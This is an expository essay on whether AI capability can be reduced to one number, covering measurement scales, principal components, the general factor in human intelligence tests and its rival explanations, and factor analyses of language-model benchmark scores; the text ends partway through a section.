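# Measuring AI capability as one number across minds

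## What a single measure of capability would have to do

Researchers measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by giving it a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and counting its successes. Leading systems have scores on dozens of benchmarks, but people mostly want one number for comparisons and forecasts. Research groups therefore combine benchmark results into indexes such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and forecasters such as Elon Musk predict when AI will be "smarter than all humans combined".

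Measuring AI capability as one number across minds assumes that a single mind's many abilities can be reduced to a scalar (a single number). It also assumes that the numbers for many minds can be added into a total and compared with a machine's number. Either assumption could hold without the other. Temperature is a single number, but adding the temperatures of two rooms doesn't produce a meaningful total. Two shopping lists can be combined into one without being reduced to a number.

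### Capability and tendency

Capability here means what a system can do when it tries. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue that a model has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They leave open whether a model can have intentions.

To test such a claim, an evaluator has to choose tasks and decide what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin's example is a man named Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the test vases all come from the Yuan dynasty, Kevin's results are evidence of his skill with Ming vases only so far as the two kinds are alike. The evaluator also has to fix the background conditions. For a language model, these include the instructions a developer inserts before the user's first message and the method for picking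 each next word. A capability score therefore describes a model under stated conditions, and changing those conditions can change the score.

What a system tends to do, which researchers call its propensity, is separate from what it can do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model may know how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon and still refrain. An assessor needs to know both capability and propensity to judge how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes in its section on dangerous capabilities.

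Capabilities and propensities also need different kinds of scale. More of a capability never makes success less likely, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, the three options pay $10, $15 and $5. A reckless chooser takes the 1% chance of $500 and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, while a chooser between these extremes takes the 50% chance of $30, which pays the most on average. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced scales for 28 propensities, each running from −3 to +3. A score on which higher is always better cannot represent such traits, so the question of a single number concerns only capability.

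### Order, differences and ratios

Numbers have more structure than many of the things people assign them to. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by how much of that structure is meaningful, and three of its types matter here.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which. Squaring the ten numbers would lose no information, because each mineral would still rank above those it scratches.

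On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as one from 20 to 30. But the zero point is arbitrary, so ratios are not meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the standard example that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6, and on the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, the ratio is about 1.1.

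A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so multiples are also meaningful. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank, whether we measure in metres or inches.

Different claims about AI require different kinds of scale. "Model A is more capable than model B" requires only a scale that puts models in order. "Progress is speeding up" compares one gain with another, so it requires a scale on which differences are meaningful. If three successive models score 10, 20 and 28, the gains are 10 and then 8, and progress seems to be slowing. Squaring the scores, which an ordinal scale permits because their order stays the same, gives 100, 400 and 784. The gains are then 300 and 384, and progress seems to be speeding up, but neither description is right if only the order is meaningful.

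"Twice as capable" also needs a true zero, a score that means no capability at all. A benchmark score of zero means only that a system solved none of the tasks. A schoolchild who fails every question on a university mathematics paper still knows some mathematics. For the same reason, solving 40 tasks rather than 20 doesn't show that a system is twice as capable.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, to illustrate the difficulty. A gain of 20 percentage points, or 60 more problems solved, might reflect a broad advance in mathematical skill or one new technique that solves 60 similar problems, and the score alone doesn't show which. The essay concludes that such scores can be used to rank models loosely and track milestones, but not to draw inferences from the slope of a curve. Even the ranking can be wrong if a model scores low because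 of some incidental weakness.

The scratch test only ranks materials by hardness, but that is a limit of the test. Other methods, named after Brinell, Vickers and Knoop, put hardness on a ratio scale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. So a ratio scale for capability may be possible even though we lack one today, but writing capability as a number does not show that such a scale exists. *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) argues that researchers who claim to measure an attribute must both show that it is quantitative and build an instrument to measure it. In Michell's view, psychologists had mostly skipped the first task.

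The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's types to guide the design of statistical software, because this ignores both old criticisms and newer methods of data analysis. Their objection doesn't affect the point about claims. If a true statement would become false when someone relabels the scale in a way the evidence can't rule out, the statement is not a finding about the thing measured.

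### When quantities add

Adding the capabilities of many minds requires still more. A two-metre rod and a three-metre rod laid end to end measure five metres, so adding their lengths corresponds to physically joining the rods. Early theorists of measurement, including Hermann von Helmholtz and Norman Campbell, based their account of addition on such operations. They proved that if objects can be ordered, and joined in a way that behaves like addition, numbers that add will represent them correctly. Weights heaped on one pan of a balance also meet these conditions.

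A true zero is not enough to make a quantity add. The kelvin scale has one, but mixing two buckets of water at 300 kelvin gives water at 300 kelvin, not 600. Even when a quantity does add, the total can depend on how the parts are joined. Two ten-ohm resistors have a combined resistance of 20 ohms in series but 5 ohms in parallel.

The "combined" capability of several minds has no meaning until someone specifies how to combine them. People can vote, divide a job into parts, or work separately and keep the best answer, and we have no reason to expect one formula to fit all of these. Adding up scores also gives an arbitrary total if the scale has no true zero. IQ tests set the average score at 100 by convention, so the scores of eight billion people would add up to about 800 billion. If the average were set at 0 instead, they would add up to zero, and a machine that scored one point above average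 would outscore everybody combined.

Psychologists and physicists argued over a version of this problem for decades. Campbell held that two sensations of loudness can't be joined end to end like two rods, and that experimenters had therefore established only an order among sensations. Stevens replied that any consistent rule for assigning numbers counts as measurement if it helps describe the data. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey developed an approach between these positions, which they called conjoint measurement. The experimenter observes how two attributes jointly determine a third, as the temperature and pressure of a gas determine its volume. If the order of the volumes meets certain conditions, the experimenter can construct scales of temperature and pressure with meaningful differences, without joining anything end to end.

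Conjoint measurement might in principle apply to ability and task difficulty, with success as their joint effect. That would answer Campbell's objection to measuring a single mind. It would not provide a way to combine two minds, because conjoint measurement adds the contributions of ability and difficulty to success, not one mind's ability to another's.

### How many tests become one number

The case for reducing a mind to a single number rests on correlation. If a large group of people takes a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test, and those who do well on one tend to do well on the other, the scores are positively correlated. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the scores have no straight-line relation and 1 means they fall exactly on a rising straight line. If both tests have the same spread and r is 0.5, people who score 10 points above average on the first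 test typically score 5 points above average on the second. When every test in a set correlates positively with every other, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold.

There are two common ways to get from such a pattern to one number. The first simply summarises the scores. The textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) defines the first principal component as the weighted sum of the variables that has the largest variance, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise raising the weights could increase the variance without limit.

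If three tests are each rescaled to a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at 0.5, the first component weights them equally, at 1/√3 each, because they are interchangeable. The unweighted sum of the scores has a variance of 6, with 3 from the tests' own variances and 3 from the six ordered pairs of different tests, at 0.5 each. Weighting each score by 1/√3 divides that variance by 3, so the first component has a variance of 2. This is two thirds (67%) of the tests' total variance of 3.

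The plain sum of ten such tests has a variance of 10 + 90 × 0.5 = 55. Dividing by 10 gives 5.5 out of a total of 10, or 55%. The share has dropped by 12 points, even though the tests are as closely related as before.

For k tests that all correlate at r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, or equivalently r + (1 − r)/k. The share falls as tests are added because the second term shrinks towards zero. Even when the tests are uncorrelated, the first component has 33% of the variance with three tests and 10% with ten. *Generic Features in the Spectral Decomposition of Correlation Matrices* (Stepanov, Herrmann and Guhr, 2021) shows that when correlations differ from pair to pair, applying the same formula to the average correlation gives the minimum share.

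The first component's share of the variance therefore can't be compared directly between test batteries of different sizes. In the three-variable data set in *Tutorial on principal component analysis, with applications in R* (2021), that share is 58%, which looks stronger than the 55% from the ten tests above. But by Stepanov and colleagues' bound, the average correlation among the three variables is at most 0.37.

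Factor analysis, the second way, starts from the hypothesis that each score is the sum of two parts, one that depends on a latent variable (a quantity researchers infer from the scores rather than observe directly) and one peculiar to that test. If a single latent variable accounts for all the correlations in the example, it accounts for exactly half the variance of each test, whether there are three tests or ten. The share no longer rises when there are fewer tests, because the model separates out the part peculiar to each one. A good fit still does not prove that one thing in the mind produces the scores, since other arrangements can give the same correlations.

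Both methods describe how members of a group differ from one another. They usually set zero at the group's average, so "twice as capable" would be undefined even if a single factor fit the data perfectly.

### Profiles and dominance

The alternative to a single number is a profile, a set of separate scores, one for each kind of ability. ADeLe, a framework for rating AI models, uses 18 dimensions, according to the *ADELE technical blog*. One profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. When one profile dominates another, we can rank them without deciding which abilities matter more, using only an ordinal scale for each ability.

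Dominance, where one person outscores another on every test, is also rarer than one might expect from a positive manifold. Suppose two people drawn at random from a population whose scores follow the bell curve take the three tests that correlate at 0.5. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives a formula for the chance that three correlated quantities are all positive. Applying it to the gaps between the two people's scores gives a one in four chance that the first person leads on all three tests, and the same chance for the second, so neither dominates in half of all pairs. At this correlation, the chance of dominance on k tests is 2/(k + 1), which falls as tests are added.

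| Tests, all correlating at 0.5 | First component's share of variance | Pairs in which one person dominates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 55% | 18% |
| 18 | 53% | 11% |

A single component can thus hold more than half the variance while most pairs of people have no order that holds across every test.

AI models can lack a single ranking in the same way. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* cites approximate FrontierMath results for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, two Google models that have since been replaced. One solved about 40% of the problems in the three easier tiers and 20% of those in the hardest, while the other solved 60% and 5%. The second model ranks higher if the two figures count equally, but the first ranks higher if the hardest tier counts double.

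## The general factor in human intelligence tests

For more than a century, psychologists have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are as different as defining words and rotating shapes. They call this pattern the positive manifold, and they call the latent variable that accounts for much of the correlation the general factor, or g. Researchers largely accept the correlations but disagree about their cause. That disagreement matters for AI because a machine may lack whatever makes human abilities correlate.

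### Spearman's schoolchildren

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's abilities with how finely they could distinguish musical notes, shades of light and weights. At a village school he had three rankings of the children's intelligence, one for cleverness in class and two for common sense outside it. Every ranking correlated positively with every sensory test. The nine correlations averaged 0.38, and the lowest was 0.25.

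Noisy measurements make a correlation look weaker than it is, so Spearman devised a correction. He divided the correlation between two traits by √(a × b), where a is how well different measures of the first trait agree and b is the same for the second. The intelligence rankings agreed at 0.55 and the sensory tests at 0.25. The correlation between the two traits was 0.38, and 0.38/√(0.55 × 0.25) is about 1. Spearman concluded that what the intelligence rankings had in common was also what the sensory tests had in common.

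That claim was too strong. The correction more than doubles the raw figure, and it is sensitive to the numbers under the square root. If the sensory tests had correlated with each other at 0.35, the corrected figure would have been 0.87. The samples were also small. At another school Spearman had 33 children, and for the comparisons with pitch he kept only the 22 who took music lessons.

The correlations at that school have held up better than the correction. Pupils' marks in classics, French, English and mathematics, their scores on a pitch test and their rankings in music were all positively correlated, from 0.40 (pitch and music) to 0.83 (classics and French). The average correlation was 0.61, so the first principal component accounts for at least 68% of the variance.

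If one factor produces all the correlations, the correlation between any two tests should also equal the product of their loadings. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. Classics has a loading of 0.96 and music 0.65, which predicts a correlation of 0.62, and the observed correlation was 0.63. For mathematics and pitch, the predicted correlation is 0.50, and the correlation in the children's scores was 0.45.

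Spearman found exceptions when two tests were very similar. Latin translation and Latin grammar shared something that they did not share with French prose and dictation. After correction, the common element in the Latin tests correlated with the common element in the French tests at 0.86 rather than 1. He attributed the correlations among dissimilar tests to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". This wording allows for more than one function, which makes it compatible with most later theories.

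### From one factor to a hierarchy

Cyril Burt collected more data and showed that the product rule failed too often for one factor to be enough. Tests with similar content, such as two verbal tests, correlated more strongly than g could explain. In 1938 Louis Thurstone went further and proposed seven separate "primary mental abilities" with no general ability above them.

Good tests of Thurstone's seven abilities correlated, which they would not have done if he had been right. In *Factorial Analysis of Thurstone's Seven Primary Abilities*, Goodman analysed the scores of 170 first-year engineering students and found a general factor alongside factors for reasoning, words and, tentatively, memory. Thurstone replied that it is hard to build a test that draws on only one ability. This is true, and one of the rival explanations of g starts from it. Thurstone later accepted that the abilities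 were correlated.

In his 1993 book, John Carroll brought the two sides together by reanalysing more than 460 sets of test data. He arranged abilities in three levels. *Giftedness* lists these as g at the top, eight broad abilities in the middle and over 70 narrow ones at the bottom. Raymond Cattell and John Horn had already worked out a similar middle level. Their best-known distinction is between fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge a person has built up.

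Psychologists now call the combined scheme the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) count about 16 broad abilities in the current version. Besides the two above, these abilities include visual processing, short-term memory, processing speed, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing.

The shared name suggests more agreement than there was. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that test author Richard Woodcock brokered the name in 1999 for practical reasons, while two test batteries were in preparation. Horn and Carroll disagreed about g, which sits at the top of the most widely used model of human abilities. Horn rejected it outright as a statistical abstraction. Carroll defended it, but admitted that it might be "merely a mathematical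 artifact".

Critics have also called the model circular, since the Woodcock-Johnson tests were designed around the theory and their results were then used to confirm it. McGrew, who worked on those tests, accepts this criticism for the early years but cites a later analysis of six batteries and more than 3,900 people, which supported the model's placement of 65 out of 66 tests. That analysis is good evidence for the middle level of the model, but it does not settle whether g is a real ability or a summary.

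### How large the factor is

*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* states that g usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests. Ilić and Gignac put the average correlation between tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

In a typical example, a Scottish sample took an eleven-part version of the Wechsler adult intelligence test. All 55 correlations between the parts were positive, and they averaged 0.42, so the first component accounted for at least 47% of the variance. But the correlations varied widely. Vocabulary and general information correlated at 0.72, while repeating strings of digits and assembling puzzles correlated at only 0.14.

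A factor computed from one set of tests might reflect only that set. To check, Wendy Johnson and colleagues (2004) gave three batteries to the same people, extracted a g factor from each, and found that the three were completely correlated. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated this with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. Many of the tests measured perception and dexterity, and few were verbal. The g factors still correlated at 0.95 or more, except in pairs that included the Cattell Culture Fair Test, where the lowest correlation was 0.77.

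These are correlations between latent variables, so people's actual total scores would correlate less strongly. The exception, the Cattell test, consists of four very similar pattern-puzzle tasks, so its g was partly a measure of skill at those puzzles. A general factor is stable across batteries when each battery covers a broad range of tasks.

### What g predicts

g, a summary of test scores, is of interest mainly because it also predicts school achievement, income, health and length of life. Job performance is the best-studied outcome, and estimates of how well g predicts it have fallen sharply.

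For two decades, the standard estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain why they had lowered the estimate to 0.31 the year before. They disputed a correction that earlier reviewers had applied, not the raw data.

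That correction adjusts for range restriction. When an employer hires only high scorers, staff scores are close together, so the correlation is weaker among staff than it would be among all applicants. If hiring depended on the test alone, the standard formula for the correlation among applicants is Ur/√(1 + r²(U² − 1)), where r is the correlation among staff and U is the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of staff scores. With r at 0.30 and U at 1.5, the corrected value is 0.43.

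The formula is sound, but the reviewers took U from studies that tested applicants and followed up those who were hired. About 80% of studies instead tested current employees, most of whom had not been hired through the test being studied. Sackett and colleagues argue that the range in such studies is usually only slightly restricted, so the correction is too large.

*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) then pooled studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. The correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so the three estimates of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.22 mean that test scores account for 26%, 10% and 5% of the variance in job performance.

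Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, objected that current staff can also have a much narrower range of scores than applicants. *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023) replied that the settings they describe exist but are uncommon. Other critics made the stronger point that most of the older ability data come from a US Employment Service test battery whose manual reports the spread of scores in each sample. Hunter had calculated the restriction from those figures, so there was less need to argue about its likely size.

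Even so, Hunter compared the samples with the whole working population, which varies more than the applicants for a given job. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, trace overcorrection to this use of national norms instead of local applicant pools. How much this matters is unclear, since earlier work had estimated the difference in spread at only about 10%. The debate was still going in September 2025, when *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues) reaffirmed the case for the tests.

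The result also depends on what counts as performance. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites a US Army project in which general mental ability correlated 0.15 with a factor common to supervisors' and peers' ratings, but 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency. Both figures are corrected for range restriction. Most of the studies in this dispute use ratings, which may reflect much besides skill.

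The revision also changed the ranking of selection methods. General mental ability now ranks below structured interviews (0.42), job knowledge tests (0.40) and work samples (0.33). A test built around a known task tends to predict performance better than a general score does, but the general score still has an advantage when the job is unknown or the applicant has yet to learn it.

### Where one number falls short

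Correlations between tests are weaker among people with higher scores. In 1989 Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel reported that the correlations were up to twice as high in low-IQ groups as in high-IQ groups. With ten tests, halving an average correlation of 0.5 would cut the first component's share of the variance from 55% to about 33%. Some of the decline may occur because the tests contain questions that are too easy to separate the best scorers. Correlations are positive at every level of ability, as Ilić and Gignac note, but one number describes people least well at the high end, which is the relevant range for comparisons with advanced AI.

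Another difficulty is that scores have risen very unevenly across tests. During the twentieth century, average scores rose by roughly three IQ points a decade in many countries, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on the Wechsler test of similarities, which asks what two things have in common, but only about 2 points each on general information and arithmetic. In the Scottish sample, similarities and information had the same g loading, 0.80. If g had risen and nothing else had changed, scores on these two tests should have risen about equally.

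Flynn concluded that g is useful for describing differences between people but much less useful for describing social trends. A factor that ranks people well in a given year may be a poor guide to how a population changes over fifty years. Using one factor to track successive generations of AI models carries the same risk.

Individual profiles are also more uneven than a strong general factor suggests. Suppose ten tests are scored on the usual IQ scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 (so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115), and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. The gap between a person's best and worst scores would then average about 33 points, roughly the distance from an average score to the top 2% of the population. Measurement error would explain some of the gap, but not all of it.

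IQ gives a person's place in a population. Early testers calculated it as a ratio, dividing a child's "mental age" by actual age and multiplying by 100. Modern tests instead convert raw scores to fit a bell curve, so an IQ of 130 means a place in roughly the top 2%, not 30% more ability than average. If everyone improved at every task but kept the same rank, test publishers would reset the average and everyone's IQ would stay the same. Arthur Jensen, the best-known modern defender of g, suggested that response times might one day provide a ratio scale, since a second is a true unit. IQ tests have no such unit, and looking for one assumes that ability is a quantity, which Michell questions.

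The general factor depends on a population in the same way. In a group of identical people, test scores would not vary, so the correlations between them would be undefined and there would be no g to extract, however clever the people were.

### A common cause

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates psychometric g, a statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain it. The simplest theory is that psychological g exists. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and Jensen as the speed or efficiency of the brain's neural processes.

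van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare this theory to a set of cheap thermometers. Carry them from place to place and their readings rise and fall together, because the temperature causes all of them. Factor analysis of the readings would recover something real. An economic index works the other way round, since it summarises the fortunes of many companies and causes none of them. The mathematics does not reveal whether g is like temperature or like the index.

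*Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* points out that the common-cause theory also treats g as an ability at work inside each person, although psychologists compute it from differences between people. But a source of those differences need not be part of the mechanism that produces each person's performance. Hours of practice may explain much of the difference in skill between two chess players, but we could know those hours and still know almost nothing about how either player chooses a move.

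The theory's main weakness is that researchers still don't agree on what the cause is after a century of research. Its main strength is simplicity, since one variable accounts for most of a large table of correlations. Three other theories account for the same table without assuming a general ability.

### Overlapping samples

Godfrey Thomson published a rival theory in 1916. He proposed that the mind contains a great many small processes, and that strength in one does not predict strength in another. Any test draws on some of these processes, so two tests correlate because they happen to share some.

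If there are 1,000 such processes, each varying between people with a variance of 1, a test score that sums 500 of them drawn at random has a variance of 500. A second test draws its own 500, and on average 250 of those are also in the first test. The shared processes contribute 250 to the covariance, which measures how far two scores vary together, and the rest contribute nothing. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, or 250/500 = 0.5.

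That is about the average correlation in real test batteries, even though the model contains no general ability. The correlations would also vary little. The number of shared processes varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 8, so around 95% of the correlations would fall between 0.47 and 0.53.

Tests can draw on different shares of the processes. If one test uses a fraction p of N processes and another uses a fraction q, they share pqN on average. Dividing this number by the square root of the product of the two variances, pN and qN, gives a correlation of √(pq). Two complex tests that each use 80% of the processes would correlate at 0.8, and two simple ones that each use 20% would correlate at 0.2. This fits the observation that complex tests tend to have higher g loadings.

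Since √(pq) is √p × √q, the correlation between any two tests is the product of one number for each test. This is Spearman's rule, with √p as the loading. Thomson's model therefore produces the correlations that Spearman took as evidence of a common function, without including such a function.

Even the agreement between batteries follows from Thomson's model, in which the general factor corresponds to the sum of all 1,000 processes. Each test that uses half of the processes correlates with that sum at √0.5, or 0.71, and among people with the same sum, the tests would on average not correlate. If two batteries each contain ten different tests of this kind, their total scores correlate at 0.91 and their general factors at 1. *Still just 1 g* therefore shows that broad batteries measure the same thing, but that thing could be a sum of many processes.

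Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised several objections to the idea that each test draws on a random sample of mental processes. Some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although they should draw on few processes. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards look like nearly the same task, yet their correlation is often modest, while some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly. Brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the rest, which is hard to explain if tests draw at random on half the mind. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all of these observations are robust. The brain-damage objection is the most serious for purely random sampling, though a version in which related processes cluster together could account for the damage pattern.

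### Abilities that help one another grow

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others to develop. A child with a large vocabulary follows explanations more easily and so learns to reason better, and better reasoning helps the child to work out what new words mean. They called the theory mutualism and borrowed its equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

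dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and aᵢ is its growth rate. Kᵢ is the limit ability i would reach on its own, which depends on the person's genes and environment. The first term gives S-shaped growth towards that limit. The second term adds the growth contributed by every other ability j, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of that effect. The limits are uncorrelated, so the model does not start with a general ability.

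Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, at xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. If two abilities each have a limit of 10 and Mᵢⱼ between them is 0.25, both end at 13.3. Raising one limit to 14 brings that ability to 17.6 and the other to 14.4, even though the other's limit has not changed. Across many people, the two abilities would correlate at 0.47.

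The more abilities there are, the less they need to help each other to produce the same average correlation. With ten abilities, a strength of 0.075 is enough for an average correlation of 0.5. Van der Maas and colleagues show that when all the strengths are equal, the model implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings.

Gilles Gignac objected that g appears to be stable from the age of three, whereas mutualism should make the correlations grow through childhood. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan disputed his main premise. Mutualism has direct evidence from people followed over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* drew on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies made greater gains in reasoning, and those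 who reasoned better made greater gains in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted the changes better than a g model or one based on Cattell's theory that people use fluid reasoning to acquire knowledge.

This is stronger evidence than more correlations would be, because a simple common-cause model does not predict that pattern of gains. But it covers only two abilities and two occasions, and an outside influence such as good schooling could help people who start ahead in one ability gain in the other.

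### A shared bottleneck

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they hold that tests correlate because they share processes, but they drop the assumption that tests draw on all processes equally. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that, in their theory, tests use domain-general processes more often than specialised ones. The general processes are mainly executive ones, such as holding a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. A verbal and a spatial test may share few specialised processes but still both depend on attention.

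Kovacs and Conway also changed how the processes combine. In Thomson's model, strength in one process makes up for weakness in another, because the score is a sum. In theirs, a person has to meet a problem's executive and specialised demands separately. If someone has a 50% chance of meeting the executive demands and a 90% chance of meeting the spatial ones, the chance of solving the problem is 45%. Perfect spatial skill would raise it only to 50%.

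Weak executive processes therefore hold a person back on every kind of test, which produces strong correlations among low scorers. People with strong executive processes rarely fail for that reason, so their scores depend on specialised skills and the correlations are weaker. The theory explains the pattern Detterman and Daniel found, which the basic version of Thomson's model does not. As in Thomson's model, g summarises the overlap and has no causal effect.

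### Telling the accounts apart

Correlations from a single testing session cannot decide between these theories, since all four can reproduce them. Evidence about change is more useful.

If one ability improves, mutualism predicts that others will improve too. In the example with ten abilities, raising one ability's limit would eventually raise each of the others by about a fifth as much as it raises that ability. Training studies usually find weak transfer, mostly to closely related skills. That rules out strong mutual help but not the weak help that the model needs. A common cause is compatible with no transfer, because practice may improve a skill without changing g. The sampling theories predict that transfer depends on how many processes two tasks share.

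A brain injury that damages a single general resource should lower every test score, and so should one that damages executive processes. An injury to a specialised process should lower only the scores on tests that use it. Both patterns would fit process overlap theory. The common-cause theory can also explain the selective pattern, but only through the specific abilities it includes alongside g.

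No single result decides between the theories, and they can be combined. Van der Maas and colleagues now propose a network that includes overlapping samples, mutual help and some central processes. The evidence from humans supports psychometric g very strongly and psychological g much less.

### Minds built differently

Researchers have found a positive manifold in orangutans, dogs, deer and mice as well as in people, so it is probably not a product of schooling or written tests. But these are all mammals with similarly organised brains, so the findings are weak evidence about minds with a different design.

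If the human g comes from a property of nerve tissue, such as its efficiency, there is no reason to expect machines to share it. A different common cause could still make machines' scores on different tests rise together. For example, companies with larger budgets can improve everything about their systems at once, in which case the cause would be the companies' spending rather than any faculty of the machines. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor in language models' scores, but that factor by itself doesn't identify its cause any more than the human one does.

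In Thomson's model, the correlations between tests depend on which processes the tests share in the mind being tested. A computer that checks spelling with one program and plays chess with another uses separate processes, so its skill at one would not predict its skill at the other. A single network that uses the same processes for both could show a strong correlation. Two tests that overlap heavily in people might not overlap at all in an AI system, and human g loadings would then not show which tests are most informative for that system.

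According to mutualism, skills that a system learns together might strengthen one another, as vocabulary and reasoning seem to in adolescents, and so become correlated. If engineers train the skills separately and then join the finished parts, the skills can't help one another grow, so the theory predicts no correlation from that source.

Process overlap theory focuses on bottlenecks, such as the limits on people's attention and working memory, which affect almost everything they do. A machine with a vast working memory might instead fail mainly because it loses track of long tasks or cannot check its own work. Its scores would correlate across the tests that expose that weakness, and the resulting general factor would measure something different from what g measures in people.

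## The common factor in AI benchmark scores

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also show a positive manifold, and the correlations are usually stronger than those between people's scores on mental tests. To look for a general factor, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, then apply the psychologists' methods. But models differ from a population of schoolchildren because a few companies build most of the leading ones, improve them every few months and try to make them do well on the same tests, all of which can make scores correlate.

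### One factor or three

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, most of them variants of GPT-3 and its contemporaries. The models' scores on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, had an average correlation of 0.56. Factor analysis identified three abilities. Comprehension of text accounted for 33% of the variance, language modelling (predicting the next word) for 31% and reasoning for 17%. They concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic".

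The same scores also contain a large common component. The average correlation among the 27 tasks is 0.56, so the first principal component accounts for at least 58% of the variance, near the top of the range for people. The three factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, much as Thurstone's supposedly separate abilities did. The three-factor model fitted poorly, as the researchers expected with only 29 AI models.

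The paper's best evidence against a single ability comes from instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Models with this training tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) but to predict ordinary text worse (−0.50). If both skills depended on a single ability, they would rise or fall together.

The number of factors also depends on choices researchers make in advance. For example, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes models by several latent skills and assumes these skills are uncorrelated, so no general factor can appear above them.

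Ilić and Gignac used far more models. They started with 3,862 from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. Scores on their 12 tests all correlated positively, at 0.73 on average. They expected to find four broad abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, but neither that structure nor a single factor fit the data. A general factor combined with a smaller factor for knowledge and reading did fit, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

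That factor could be intelligence, meaning the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, or achievement, meaning good performance on what training has covered. Krakauer cites the study as evidence for achievement. Ilić and Gignac lean that way in places, but they call the factor "artificial general ability" and leave the question open. Their tests could hardly have settled it, since two of the three used as measures of fluid reasoning were school mathematics and none used abstract patterns.

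### Why the correlations are stronger than in people

Better measurement explains a little under half of the difference. A model does not get tired, so a benchmark can have thousands of questions. Ilić and Gignac report a median reliability of 0.97 for their tests, where 1 would mean no measurement error, and suggest that 0.75 to 0.80 is realistic for the parts of a human IQ test. If two tests are equally reliable, Spearman's correction divides their correlation by that reliability. This raises the average correlation from about 0.48 to 0.61 for humans, but only from 0.73 to 0.75 for models.

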